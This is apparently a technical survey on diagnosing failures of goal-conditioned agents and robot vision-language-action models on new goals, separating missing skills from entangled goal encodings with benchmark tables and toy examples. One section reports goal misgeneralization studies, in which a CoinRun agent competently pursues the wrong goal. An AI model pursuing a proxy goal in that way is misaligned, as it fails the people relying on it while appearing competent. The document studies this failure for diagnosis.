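# Diagnosing Failures on New Goals in Goal-Conditioned Agents: Missing Skills or Entangled Goal Encodings

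## Goal-conditioned agents and how they fail on new goals

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that receives a goal along with its observations and chooses actions to achieve it. The goal might be a spot in a maze, a picture of the desired scene or a written instruction. Because one network handles every goal, its designers hope it will also handle goals that were absent from training, but it often fails. Li (2025) gives an example in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*. The robot model π0 had learned ten tasks in one simulated tabletop scene, including putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting the bowl on top of a cabinet, and it succeeded in about 95% of its attempts at them. When instructed to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, it failed in all ten attempts.

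Perhaps π0 never learned the movement. No demonstration shows the arm carrying a small box from the cream cheese's spot up to the cabinet, and gripping the box in one task and reaching the cabinet in another may not add up to the whole motion. Or perhaps the network can produce the whole motion and the new sentence doesn't call it up, because training tied each familiar sentence to one complete routine instead of to an object and a destination. (Exact definitions of the two causes take some care, since both depend on which goal inputs count as allowed.)

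The two explanations call for different repairs. If the movement is missing, the agent needs demonstrations of it or practice at it. If the goal input is at fault, it is better to change how the agent encodes goals, because new demonstrations might fix the agent's response to this sentence but not to the next new combination. An agent that lacks a behavior won't show it under any goal, but one that has it might show it as soon as someone rephrases the request or feeds in a vector that no sentence produces. Ten failures on one input therefore don't show that the robot can't perform the behavior.

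### Policies and value functions that take a goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a policy maps the current state s to an action a. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), also takes a vector z, the goal embedding, as input. The agent's goal encoder, e, computes this embedding from a goal g, so z = e(g).

Training needs some way to tell when the agent has reached a goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives every goal g a yes-or-no test on states. An action earns a reward of 0 if it leads to a state that passes the test, and −1 otherwise. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) then estimates the total future reward from state s for an agent pursuing g, and Q(s, a, g) does the same for an agent that takes action a first. Ignoring discounting and chance, the best achievable value is roughly minus the number of steps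 left to reach the goal, so the value function in effect estimates distance to the goal.

In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed learning all these values with one network, called a universal value function approximator, that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Each training episode starts from a sampled state and goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. Training moves Q(s, a, g) toward the reward plus γ times the highest Q(s′, a′, g) available from the next state s′, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Goals share weights, so what the network learns about one goal can improve its estimates for another. But if the network represents two goals almost identically, it will give them similar values even when they call for different actions.

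A reward given only for success leaves the agent little to learn from early in training, when it almost never succeeds. Hindsight relabeling addresses this problem by replaying an episode as if the agent's goal had been something it did achieve. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player who misses the net to the right but can still learn from the shot how to score on a net placed further right.

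Take a corridor of rooms A to F. An agent starts in A with the goal F, and time runs out after three moves, in D. Under the original goal every move earned −1. Relabeled with the goal D, the same three moves become a success:

| Move | Reward for goal F | Reward for goal D |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | −1 |
| B to C | −1 | −1 |
| C to D | −1 | 0 |

Relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. It requires a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for some other purpose. In a toy problem where the agent must flip n bits one at a time to match a target pattern, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard algorithm coped with at most 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabeling handled up to 50. Fifty bits allow more than 10^15 patterns, so nearly every target is new to the agent. This shows that agents can succeed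 on unseen goals, though it probably helps here that the target is given as separate numbers, one per bit.

Relabeling also determines which start-goal pairs the agent trains on. If it draws goals only from later in the same episode, the corridor episode above pairs A with B, C and D. Suppose a second episode runs from D through E to F. The data now includes every room and every step from A to F, but no training example pairs A with F.

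### OGBench and LIBERO

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset, without any practice of their own. It has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. In the mazes, the agent steers a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid to a location, which in the largest maze can take the humanoid 3,000 time steps. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm stacks cubes, opens drawers, or presses buttons to solve a light puzzle. Each environment has five fixed start-goal pairs for testing. The "navigate" and "stitch" maze datasets are especially useful for diagnosis. "Navigate" consists of long trips between random locations, while "stitch" consists of trips of at most four maze cells, so an agent may have to join as many as eight of them to reach a test goal. All the experiments in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon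 Models* (2026) use OGBench, although in a variant that fixes a single goal for each task.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests robot arms that follow written instructions. It has 130 simulated household tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm by hand. The most relevant suite here is LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share the same objects in the same layout, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction, not from the opening camera image. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists the ten tasks. The robot puts the bowl in four different places (the plate, the stove, the cabinet top and a drawer) and the wine bottle in two, but it only ever puts the cream cheese in the bowl. Training on this suite does not require a network to represent "cream cheese"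 and "in the bowl" separately, and no demonstration shows the arm taking the cream cheese anywhere else, so the data are consistent with both explanations of π0's failure. More generally, Liu and colleagues noted that a manipulation task draws on several kinds of knowledge at once, which makes it hard to determine why an attempt failed.

### How a goal becomes an embedding

In a maze, the raw goal is another state. For the OGBench ant, each state is 29 numbers describing the ant's position and the configuration and motion of its body. Only the position counts for success, so the agent has to learn from data that most of its goal input is irrelevant. A network that fails to learn this could respond differently to two goals at the same spot because the ant's legs are posed differently in each. *OGBench* (2024) offers variants that supply only the relevant numbers, such as the x and y coordinates,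 partly to help researchers locate this sort of bottleneck, but it reports no separate results for them.

Methods differ in how they encode the 29 numbers. The simplest agents feed the state and goal into one network, so the embedding is whatever the early layers compute. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) trains an explicit encoder that compresses the current state and a target state into 10 numbers. An upper policy takes the final goal and outputs the 10 numbers for a good intermediate state, about 25 steps ahead in the ant mazes. A lower policy takes only the current state and those 10 numbers, and controls the legs. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) uses embeddings in its value function. It maps the goal to a vector ψ(g) of 512 numbers and the state and action to another, φ(s, a), then scores the action by their inner product divided by √512. Every action therefore gets similar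 scores for goals with similar vectors.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as π0, maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. VLAs usually build on a network already trained on images and text. An image encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The model splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of the same length. It does the same with the robot's reading of its own joints. All these vectors pass together through a stack of transformer layers, where each vector can be updated with information from the others. The part of the model that produces actions uses the output of every layer.

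A VLA does not represent the goal in a single place. The vectors in the bottom layer depend only on the instruction's words, so they stay the same for the whole episode. In higher layers, as Li describes, the vectors at the instruction's positions change from moment to moment because they incorporate information from the camera. For each experiment, researchers have to choose whether "the goal embedding" means the vectors in the bottom layer or those in all layers.

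LIBERO's own baseline policies are simpler and take the whole instruction as a single embedding from BERT, a pretrained language model. Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction with a bare task identifier and found that the meaningful sentences brought no improvement over it. This suggests that these policies may fail on new instructions. A policy can do well on the ten sentences it was trained on while treating each as an arbitrary label, and such labels can't be combined to describe a new task.

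### What can be new about a goal

"Unseen goal" covers several situations, and they don't make the two explanations equally likely.

A goal can lie outside the training range. *VLA^2* (2025) rewrites LIBERO tasks with objects that the original scenes lack, replacing the wine bottle with a bottle of moutai, a Chinese liquor, and the bowl with a blue and white porcelain one. The instructions keep the same sentence pattern but name a new object. The encoder may have no useful vector for "moutai", and the robot may also need a different grip, so a failure could come from the goal encoding, a missing skill, or both. OGBench notes that none of its tasks test entirely new objects.

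A goal can also combine familiar parts in a new way, as the cream cheese on the cabinet does. The largest OGBench puzzle has 24 buttons and over 16 million possible patterns of lights, far more than any dataset could contain, but each button press is routine. Failure on such a goal is stronger evidence of an encoding problem, because the agent has carried out every part on request. It still isn't conclusive, because setting down a box may take a different wrist angle from setting down a bowl, and the path between two familiar places can be unfamiliar.

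Sometimes the start and the goal are each familiar and only their pairing is new, as with rooms A and F in the corridor. Reaching such a goal takes stitching, which means joining pieces of behavior that occur only in separate training trajectories. Stitching is much harder for some methods than for others. In the large ant maze, CRL reaches the test goals 83% of the time after training on the long trips of "navigate", but 11% after training on the short trips of "stitch", a dataset of the same size from the same maze. HIQL drops from 91% to 67%. Park and colleagues attribute the contrast to the value functions, which in CRL capture where the recorded trips tended to lead and in HIQL aim to capture the best route the data allow. Many agents still manage some stitching without training on the pairs in question, which the same researchers attribute, with some unease, to "the seemingly 'magical'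 generalization capabilities of neural networks".

Some apparent new goals are only changes in wording or scene. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) tests VLAs on reworded instructions ("stash the cream cheese and butter"), new distractor objects and new camera angles, and treats new combinations of behavior separately. A reworded instruction describes a result the agent has already learned to produce. If the agent succeeds with the old wording but fails with the new one in an identical scene, it can't be missing the movement. Shifting the camera or moving an object changes the state but not the goal, so a resulting failure may have nothing to do with goals.

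### What an average success rate hides

Adding the cream-cheese instruction to the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks lowers π0's average success rate from 95% to 86%. That average still looks respectable, even though the robot never reached the new goal.

Published averages can hide the same thing. These are success rates, in percent, on the five test goals of OGBench's large point maze, for agents trained on the "navigate" data. GCIVL, like CRL, learns a goal-conditioned value function and derives a policy from it. QRL learns distances between states.

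| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 76 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 53 | 45 |
| CRL | 42 | 31 | 78 | 24 | 20 | 39 |
| QRL | 95 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 96 | 86 |

GCIVL and CRL have similar average success rates, 45% and 39%, but GCIVL never reaches goal 2 or goal 4 in any of its eight training runs and almost always reaches goal 3, while CRL reaches every goal some of the time. GCIVL's two total failures and CRL's general unreliability need different explanations, and the same fix is unlikely to work for both. QRL reaches goals 2 and 4 nearly every time from the same data, so the data contain enough to reach those goals, and GCIVL's failures on them come from how it learns from the data.

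Testing on only one goal is even riskier. An older benchmark uses a single start and goal in the large ant maze. On one of its datasets, GCIQL, a method related to GCIVL, scored 64% and QRL scored 37%. On OGBench, which tests five goals in the same maze, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL scored 75%. The training data also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

Averages over training runs can be misleading in the same way. QRL's average of 40% on goal 3 has a standard deviation of 50 points across its eight runs, which is possible only if nearly every run scored close to 0 or 100. Some of those networks learned to reach goal 3 and others did not, even though they were trained with the same algorithm and data.

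## What counts as a missing skill and what counts as a bad goal encoding

Roughly, an agent lacks a skill if no goal input makes it succeed, and it has a bad goal encoding if some input would work but its encoder produces one that doesn't. Measuring either requires deciding which inputs count, whether they may change during an attempt, and which starting states the agent has to succeed from.

### The goal-to-skill map

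Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, describe an agent with a set Z of skills. Feeding the policy one element z of this set produces one way of behaving, and a map f from goals to Z determines which z to use. An agent pursuing goal g therefore follows π(a | s, f(g)). They had in mind agents that first learn varied behaviors without any goals and get the map later, but the formalism fits any goal-conditioned agent if Z is the set of permitted goal inputs and f is the goal encoder e. (What they call a skill is then a goal input. Below, "skill" means a behavior that brings about a given result from a stated set of starting states, whichever input calls it up.)

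For each start and goal, the best possible map picks the z with the highest chance of success. An encoder can do worse than that map even when Z contains everything the agent needs. In other cases, no map can help. Modirshanechi and colleagues construct a set of skills that take different routes but all end in the same state after K steps. If success means being at the goal at step K, the choice of z doesn't affect the result.

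Some definitions of a skill rule out this distinction. *VendiRL* (2025) defines a skill as a policy given a goal, so each skill is tied to a goal. Under that definition, an agent can't have a skill that its goal input fails to activate.

### Three gaps

Let S(z; g) be the policy's success rate on goal g when its weights are frozen and its goal input is z throughout the episode. Let S\* be the success rate on g of a competent reference agent with the same body, sensors and time limit. The encoder supplies e(g), so the shortfall to explain is S\* − S(e(g); g).

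Two more success rates divide it up. S_one is the highest rate that any single permitted input achieves, and S_seq is the highest rate that any permitted sequence of inputs achieves. Then

S\* − S(e(g); g) = (S\* − S_seq) + (S_seq − S_one) + (S_one − S(e(g); g)).

The three terms are the skill gap, the sequencing gap and the encoding gap. The equation holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel, and it is not a published result. The sequencing gap can't be negative because holding one input throughout counts as a sequence. The encoding gap can't be negative as long as e(g) is a permitted input. The skill gap is negative if the agent outperforms the reference.

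Suppose the four success rates are 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10:

| Who or what supplies the behavior | Success rate | Gap to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 0.95 | 0.10 (skill) |
| Frozen policy, best sequence of inputs | 0.85 | 0.25 (sequencing) |
| Frozen policy, best single input | 0.60 | 0.50 (encoding) |
| Frozen policy, encoder's own output | 0.10 | |

A better encoder could raise this agent's success from 10% to 60% without changing the policy. A planner that gave the policy a sequence of good inputs could add another 25 points. Only the last 10 points require new behavior.

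The most similar published work concerns generative models, such as image generators. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) divide a model's shortfall into two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the best possible output and the best the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best the model can produce and what a user actually gets. To isolate steerability, they had a model generate an image, then gave people five attempts at prompting the same model to reproduce it. The producibility gap was zero because the model had already made the image, but annotators still found the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time.

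The same trick should work on a goal-conditioned agent. An evaluator can run the frozen policy on an arbitrary input, record where it ends up, and command that state as a goal from the same start. If the agent now fails, the behavior isn't wholly absent, because the policy has already reached that state once, though it may have done so by luck. This only tests goals the policy happens to reach, which may not include the goals of most interest.

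### A search overestimates the skill gap

A search can't try every vector or every sequence of vectors, so the best input it finds may be worse than the true best. If a search for sequences in the example above stops at 0.70 and never finds the one that achieves 0.85, the skill gap looks like 0.25 instead of 0.10. If the search for single inputs stops at 0.40, the encoding gap looks like 0.30 instead of 0.50. The estimated skill gap is therefore never too small, and the estimated encoding gap is never too large. The estimated sequencing gap can be either, because both of the scores it compares come from searches.

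This assumes that the tester knows each input's true success rate. With few trials per input, luck tends to inflate the best score. If 100 inputs each succeed 10% of the time and the tester tries each one ten times, there is about a 72% chance that at least one succeeds four or more times. The best-scoring input therefore needs fresh trials before its score can be used as a lower bound.

### Four faults, in a toy agent

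An encoding gap shows that a better input exists, but not what is wrong with the one the encoder supplied. A hypothetical robot arm illustrates the possible problems. It has a red cube and a blue cube to put in a left or a right bin. Its demonstrations cover putting the red cube in either bin and the blue cube in the left bin, so putting the blue cube in the right bin is a new combination of familiar parts.

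The policy takes two numbers as input. The sign of the first selects the cube (negative for red, positive for blue) and matters only until the arm has gripped something. The sign of the second selects the bin (negative for left, positive for right) and matters only after that. The input (1, 1) makes the arm put the blue cube in the right bin, so the policy has that skill. If the arm couldn't lift the blue cube over the right bin's rim, no input would work, so the skill would be missing.

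**The embedding is in the wrong place.** Suppose the encoder adds a vector for the cube to a vector for the bin: (−1, 0.5) for red, (1, −0.5) for blue, (0, −1) for left and (0, 0.4) for right. The three trained combinations have the correct signs, but blue-right comes out as (1, −0.1), so the arm drops the blue cube in the left bin. Encoding cube and bin separately therefore doesn't guarantee success on a new combination. Changing the vector for "right" to (0, 1) fixes the new goal and keeps the old ones working.

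**The goal's parts are entangled.** Suppose the encoder has one arbitrary vector for each trained sentence and gives a new sentence the vector of the most similar trained one. Blue-right gets (1, −1), the vector for blue-left. The arm does exactly what it did under the previous fault, but this encoder has no vector for "right" to correct. Even if this sentence is patched, the next new combination will fail. Probes can distinguish the two encoders by measuring how the embedding shifts when "left" changes to "right". The shift is the same for both cubes in the first encoder but not in the second.

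**A word is bound to an irrelevant feature.** In this version, the blue cube sat at the back of the table in every demonstration, and the policy selects the cube at the back whenever the first number is positive. All four combinations may work until someone swaps the cubes. Then the arm takes the red cube when told to move the blue one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this kind of behavior in VLAs as retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory or location and vision only adapts how the robot carries it out.

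The agent succeeds in the swapped scene when given the input (−1, 1). But if the cubes swap places in half of the trials, neither input succeeds more than half the time, and the encoding gap over all trials is zero. The gap reappears if the experimenter may choose the input after seeing the scene, as in the best map of Modirshanechi and colleagues.

**The policy ignores the goal.** Suppose that in every demonstration only the correct bin was open and only the correct cube was in reach. The policy could tell the task from the scene alone, so it learned to respond to its goal input only when the values exceed 5 in magnitude, which the encoder never produces. An experimenter who is allowed to try (6, 6) finds an encoding gap, but one limited to values between −1 and 1 does not. When no permitted input has any effect, S(z; g) is the same for every permitted z, and the whole shortfall counts as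 a skill gap.

For that reason it's worth checking separately whether the policy responds to goals at all. Modirshanechi and colleagues define goal sensitivity as how much more often, on average, a policy achieves a goal when commanded to pursue it than when given a random command. If the toy arm succeeds at all four goals, it succeeds every time with the right command and a quarter of the time with a random one, so its goal sensitivity is 0.75. An arm that fails only on blue-right, by putting the cube in the left bin, has a goal sensitivity of 0.50, and one that ignores the goal has a goal sensitivity of 0.

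There is strong evidence that the scene often reveals the task to real robots. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions and found that it succeeded at 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for the version with instructions. The instructions were barely needed, though the model trained with them may still have used them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that a policy can carry information about the instruction but make little use of it. When the scene identified the task, the robots' behavior hardly depended on the prompt, even though a simple classifier could read the prompt's category from the models' late layers with over 99% accuracy.

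Several faults can produce the same mistake. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a larger version of the toy experiment, with four cubes and four plates in matching colors. They trained three VLAs on the four same-color pairings and tested them on the other twelve. With standard full fine-tuning, the models had success rates of 99–100% on the trained pairings and 1–8% on the new ones. On a real robot, a model told to put the blue cube on the green plate picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate.

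An entangled encoding would explain that, as would a vector for "green plate" that is slightly off. Yang and colleagues favor a third explanation, that the model uses the camera image as a stand-in for the instruction. In training, the blue plate always came next when the gripper held a blue cube. Their training method combines old camera images with new instructions, and it raised success on the new pairings to 64–84% without new demonstrations. That supports their explanation, but the method changes the policy's weights as well as its goal representation, so the result doesn't measure how much the original policy could already do.

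### Why the permitted inputs need limits

Without limits on the inputs, "some input works" is true of nearly any policy, and the skill gap disappears.

Unlimited switching between goal inputs is the simpler problem. If four goal inputs make an ant step north, south, east and west, an experimenter with a map can steer it through any maze by changing the input at every step, but the ant only walks the route the experimenter chose. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) judges a goal representation in a similar way, by the reward of the best two-level agent that could use it, in which an upper controller keeps issuing goals to a lower policy. A diagnosis should state how often the input may change and what information the person or program choosing it has, because otherwise a large sequencing gap may only measure the experimenter's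 skill.

A goal embedding with enough numbers can also make a policy do things it never learned. In a network whose first layer adds up weighted copies of the state and the goal embedding, a fixed embedding adds a constant to each unit, which acts as a bias. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that training only the biases lets a wide enough network with random, frozen weights approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A very wide random layer contains a good small network by chance, and the biases silence all the other units. In their experiments, a random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks this way, with one set of biases per task, and did about as well as a fully trained network on most of them. An embedding of tens of thousands of numbers could in principle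 make an untrained policy work in the same way. HIQL's lower policy receives an embedding of only 10 numbers, which is too few to set the biases of a wide layer independently.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer with random weights. They put a "soft prompt", a series of vectors that need not correspond to words, before the input. Each vector encodes one sample of the desired function, and the attention layer averages the samples, giving most weight to those nearest the query. The prompt therefore contains the behavior, and the network only looks it up. Better accuracy requires more vectors and larger ones. For a Lipschitz function on a two-dimensional surface, their bound on vector size grows with the square root of the number of vectors. Limiting the length and size of the goal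 input therefore rules out the most extreme constructions.

Trained networks are harder to adapt by prompting than these proofs might suggest. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors gave optimal predictions, but no prompt of six ordinary tokens did. Soft prompts even made untrained networks predict well. But no soft prompt they found adapted a trained network to an even mix of two coins, one at 20% and one at 80%, although some methods of fine-tuning the weights did.

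The strictest sensible limit permits only vectors that the encoder produces for some real goal. A looser one permits any vector of the usual length and size. In either case, an input should also work from starting states that the search didn't use, because otherwise it may encode one memorized sequence of movements. It should also still work when changed slightly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) likewise defines a language model's capability as present only if performance holds up under minor rewording. It separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

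The limit on permitted inputs can change the diagnosis. If the toy arm with the entangled encoder can receive only the vectors that the encoder produces for the four sentences, no single vector gets the blue cube into the right bin. Switching from blue-left to red-right once the arm has gripped the cube does work, because the first number no longer affects which cube the arm holds. The whole shortfall is then a sequencing gap. If the vector can instead contain any numbers between −1 and 1, (1, 1) succeeds alone, so the same shortfall is an encoding gap. Both diagnoses are valid, so a reported gap means little unless the report states which inputs were permitted.

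### Skills that exist only from certain states

A robot may be able to put a bowl on a plate from its usual starting position but fail when its arm starts halfway to a drawer. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this precise by defining, for each task, the set of states from which the policy succeeds with at least a chosen probability. They tested three VLAs on LIBERO-Goal by changing the instruction partway through a task. All three succeeded over 90% of the time on single tasks, but their average success rates after a switch were 25%, 30% and 40%.

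Chen and colleagues treat this as poor steerability rather than incompetence, because the policies can do every task. But their condition for competence at a task covers only states that appear in that task's own demonstrations, and the switch often happens in other states. From those states, the policy may have no suitable movement under any instruction. That would be a skill gap for those starting states, even though the skill gap is near zero for the usual ones. Distinguishing this skill gap from poor steerability would require searching for a better input from the exact state where the switch failed.

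The same input z can also produce different behavior in different places. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) attributes this to policies that depend on irrelevant context, such as absolute position or the visual background. When that context changes between training and use, z no longer reliably produces the behavior it produced in training. An encoder that assigns one fixed vector to each goal can't correct for this, but one that also takes the current state as input might.

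### Where the encoder ends and the policy begins

All three gaps depend on a boundary between encoder and policy. LIBERO's baseline policies have an obvious one at the BERT embedding, and HIQL has one at the 10 numbers that its lower policy takes as input. In a VLA trained as a single network, the boundary could be at any layer.

We can't tell from behavior alone where the encoder ends and the policy begins. If the toy encoder doubled all its numbers and the policy halved them, the arm would move exactly as before. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a similar result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They showed that many different pairs of a reward function and a planner that pursues it produce the same policy, and that preferring simple pairs doesn't single out the true one. The problem is milder for encoders and policies because researchers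 can replace the vectors at any layer of the network.

But the choice of layer still matters. If the cut comes at the words of the instruction, the permitted inputs are sentences, and a failure counts as a skill gap if no rewording or series of instructions can fix it. If the cut comes just before the last layer, the "goal input" nearly specifies the action, so replacing it can make the robot do almost anything. π0's failure with the cream cheese could be a skill gap at the first cut and an encoding gap at the second. Once an experimenter has chosen the cut and the permitted inputs, the size of each gap is a fact about the network. The most useful cut is probably where an engineer could make the repair.

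With joint training, the part that caused a problem may not be the part that now needs repair. *H2RBench* (2026) tested XSkill, a method that learns a skill encoder and a policy that takes the encoder's output as input. On simple tasks such as pick-and-place, the encoder often collapsed, giving nearly the same vector for every input, and the policy came to act as if it had no skill input. Giving such a policy a perfect encoder afterwards wouldn't help, since it never learned to respond to different vectors. If the policy is frozen, the failure therefore appears as a missing skill, even though it began in the encoder.

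### Causes outside the pair

An agent with a good goal embedding and the right movements can still fail because, for instance, it doesn't see the cube properly. Changing the goal input won't fix this, so the failure counts toward the skill gap unless the reference agent has the same trouble. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, a 2026 study of models that handle both images and text, suggests a way to check. It measures performance on a task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the preceding steps supplied, and with false results supplied. For a robot, one could supply the true positions of the objects, leave the goal input unchanged, and conclude that the problem was perception if the robot now succeeds.

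Errors in long-range values are harder to spot. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount γ of 0.99, the ideal values of two states 3,000 and 2,999 steps from the goal differ by about 10⁻¹³. Any realistic error in the learned values is far larger than that, so a policy that depends on them can't reliably choose the better direction, even if the agent walks well and its goal embedding is accurate. A nearby intermediate goal restores a usable signal, so the failure shows up as a sequencing gap.

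Time limits are the last common cause. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the best policy can differ depending on whether the agent has to reach the goal within K steps, at exactly step K, or as often as possible. In their example, an agent can cross a river by jumping, which is quick but usually fails, or by taking a bridge, which is slow but reliable. A policy that always takes the bridge has the skill only if the limit leaves enough time to cross it.

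However, an agent often runs out of time because something else went wrong. *SkillFM* (2026) tested a language-model agent on 274 simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. All 46 failed attempts used all 50 steps, but in 39 of them the agent never picked up the right kind of object, in some cases because it took a similar one, such as a mug instead of a cup. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with more steps, but the logs don't show whether the fault lay in the embedding, in the model that turns it into a skill, or in the agent that carries out the skill.

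## What the agent was trying to do when it failed

The easiest first step in telling an encoding gap from a skill gap is to look at what the agent did when it failed. If a robot told to pick up the left cup smoothly lifts the middle one, it can evidently lift cups, so the fault probably lies in how it handles the goal. If it reaches for the left cup and knocks it over, it more likely lacks the skill. This test needs only a record of each attempt and a rule for deciding what the agent was trying to do. It requires no access to the network and no further training.

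### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) drew a similar distinction for reinforcement learning agents in general. In a capability generalization failure, an agent in an unfamiliar situation does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

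Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them wherever they were placed. Neither change to the training levels added a new obstacle or movement, so the original agent could probably already run and jump well enough to reach the coin.

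An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would hit an invisible coin and used that rate as a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which would look like partial success if a baseline agent hadn't got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and ran right past it.

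The same behavior can also fit several wrong goals. In the training levels, the coin sat next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall or simply to move right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But its value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different wrong goals.

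Langosco and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation, which they tried in a small grid world. It compares a recorded path's average probability across agents that each pursue a possible goal cell with its average probability across arbitrary policies. When a policy walked to the goal's old location, its path was millions of times more probable under the goal-directed agents than under the arbitrary policies. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its start moved, the calculation gave a 7% probability that the behavior was goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so robotics researchers use simpler evidence, such as which object the gripper approaches.

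Goal misgeneralization differs from an encoding gap. The CoinRun agent has no separate goal input, and whatever goal it pursues is built into its weights. A goal-conditioned robot that fetched the middle cup regardless of its input would also be pursuing the wrong goal competently, but its shortfall would count as a skill gap, like that of the toy arm that ignored its goal.

### Robots that reach for the right object

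Irving Fang, Juexiao Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, scored VLAs on intention and success separately. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm puts one object on or in another. Some tasks introduce unfamiliar objects, some reword the instruction, and some add clutter. An attempt counts as having the correct intention if the gripper comes within 5 centimeters of the object it should pick up, at any moment. Two further scores record whether the gripper grasps that object and whether the robot completes the task. These are the averages over the whole benchmark, in percent:

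| Model | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on other robot data | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, trained on one robot dataset only | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

All of these except Octo build on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Irving Fang and colleagues report that most such VLAs have intention scores of 80–100%, and conclude that the robots generally attempt the right task but can't execute it reliably.

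However, much of the gap between intention and success comes from clumsiness that has nothing to do with new goals. On the benchmark's four standard tasks, which involve familiar objects, the pretrained π0 approached the right object 99% of the time but succeeded in only 47.6% of attempts. When the object to pick up was unfamiliar, the figures were 93.8% and 49.3%.

The intention score also gives full credit to a robot that grasps the right object but carries it to the wrong place. When Yang and colleagues told a robot to put a blue cube on a green plate, it put the cube on the blue plate, which would count as having the correct intention. When INT-ACT used unfamiliar destinations, such as a keyboard, the pretrained π0 approached the right object every time but completed the task in only 24.4% of attempts. It may have placed objects badly, or the word "keyboard" may have failed to direct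 it to the keyboard.

Some of INT-ACT's detailed results suggest encoding problems even at the reaching stage. SpatialVLA approached a Coke can in every attempt when the destination was a plate, but in only 17% of attempts when it was a keyboard and 13% when it was a wheel, even though the can and the required reach were the same. An entangled encoding could explain this, but the unfamiliar object in the image might also have disrupted the model. A second result is harder to attribute to an unfamiliar object. SpatialVLA's intention score for putting a carrot on a plate fell from 100% to 4% when the verb in the instruction was reworded. The task was the same, so a missing reaching skill can't explain the drop.

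### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Yu Fang, Yuchun Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, reached a very different conclusion from INT-ACT's. They first tested three VLAs on the LIBERO tasks they had trained on, with and without the written instruction. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
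|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
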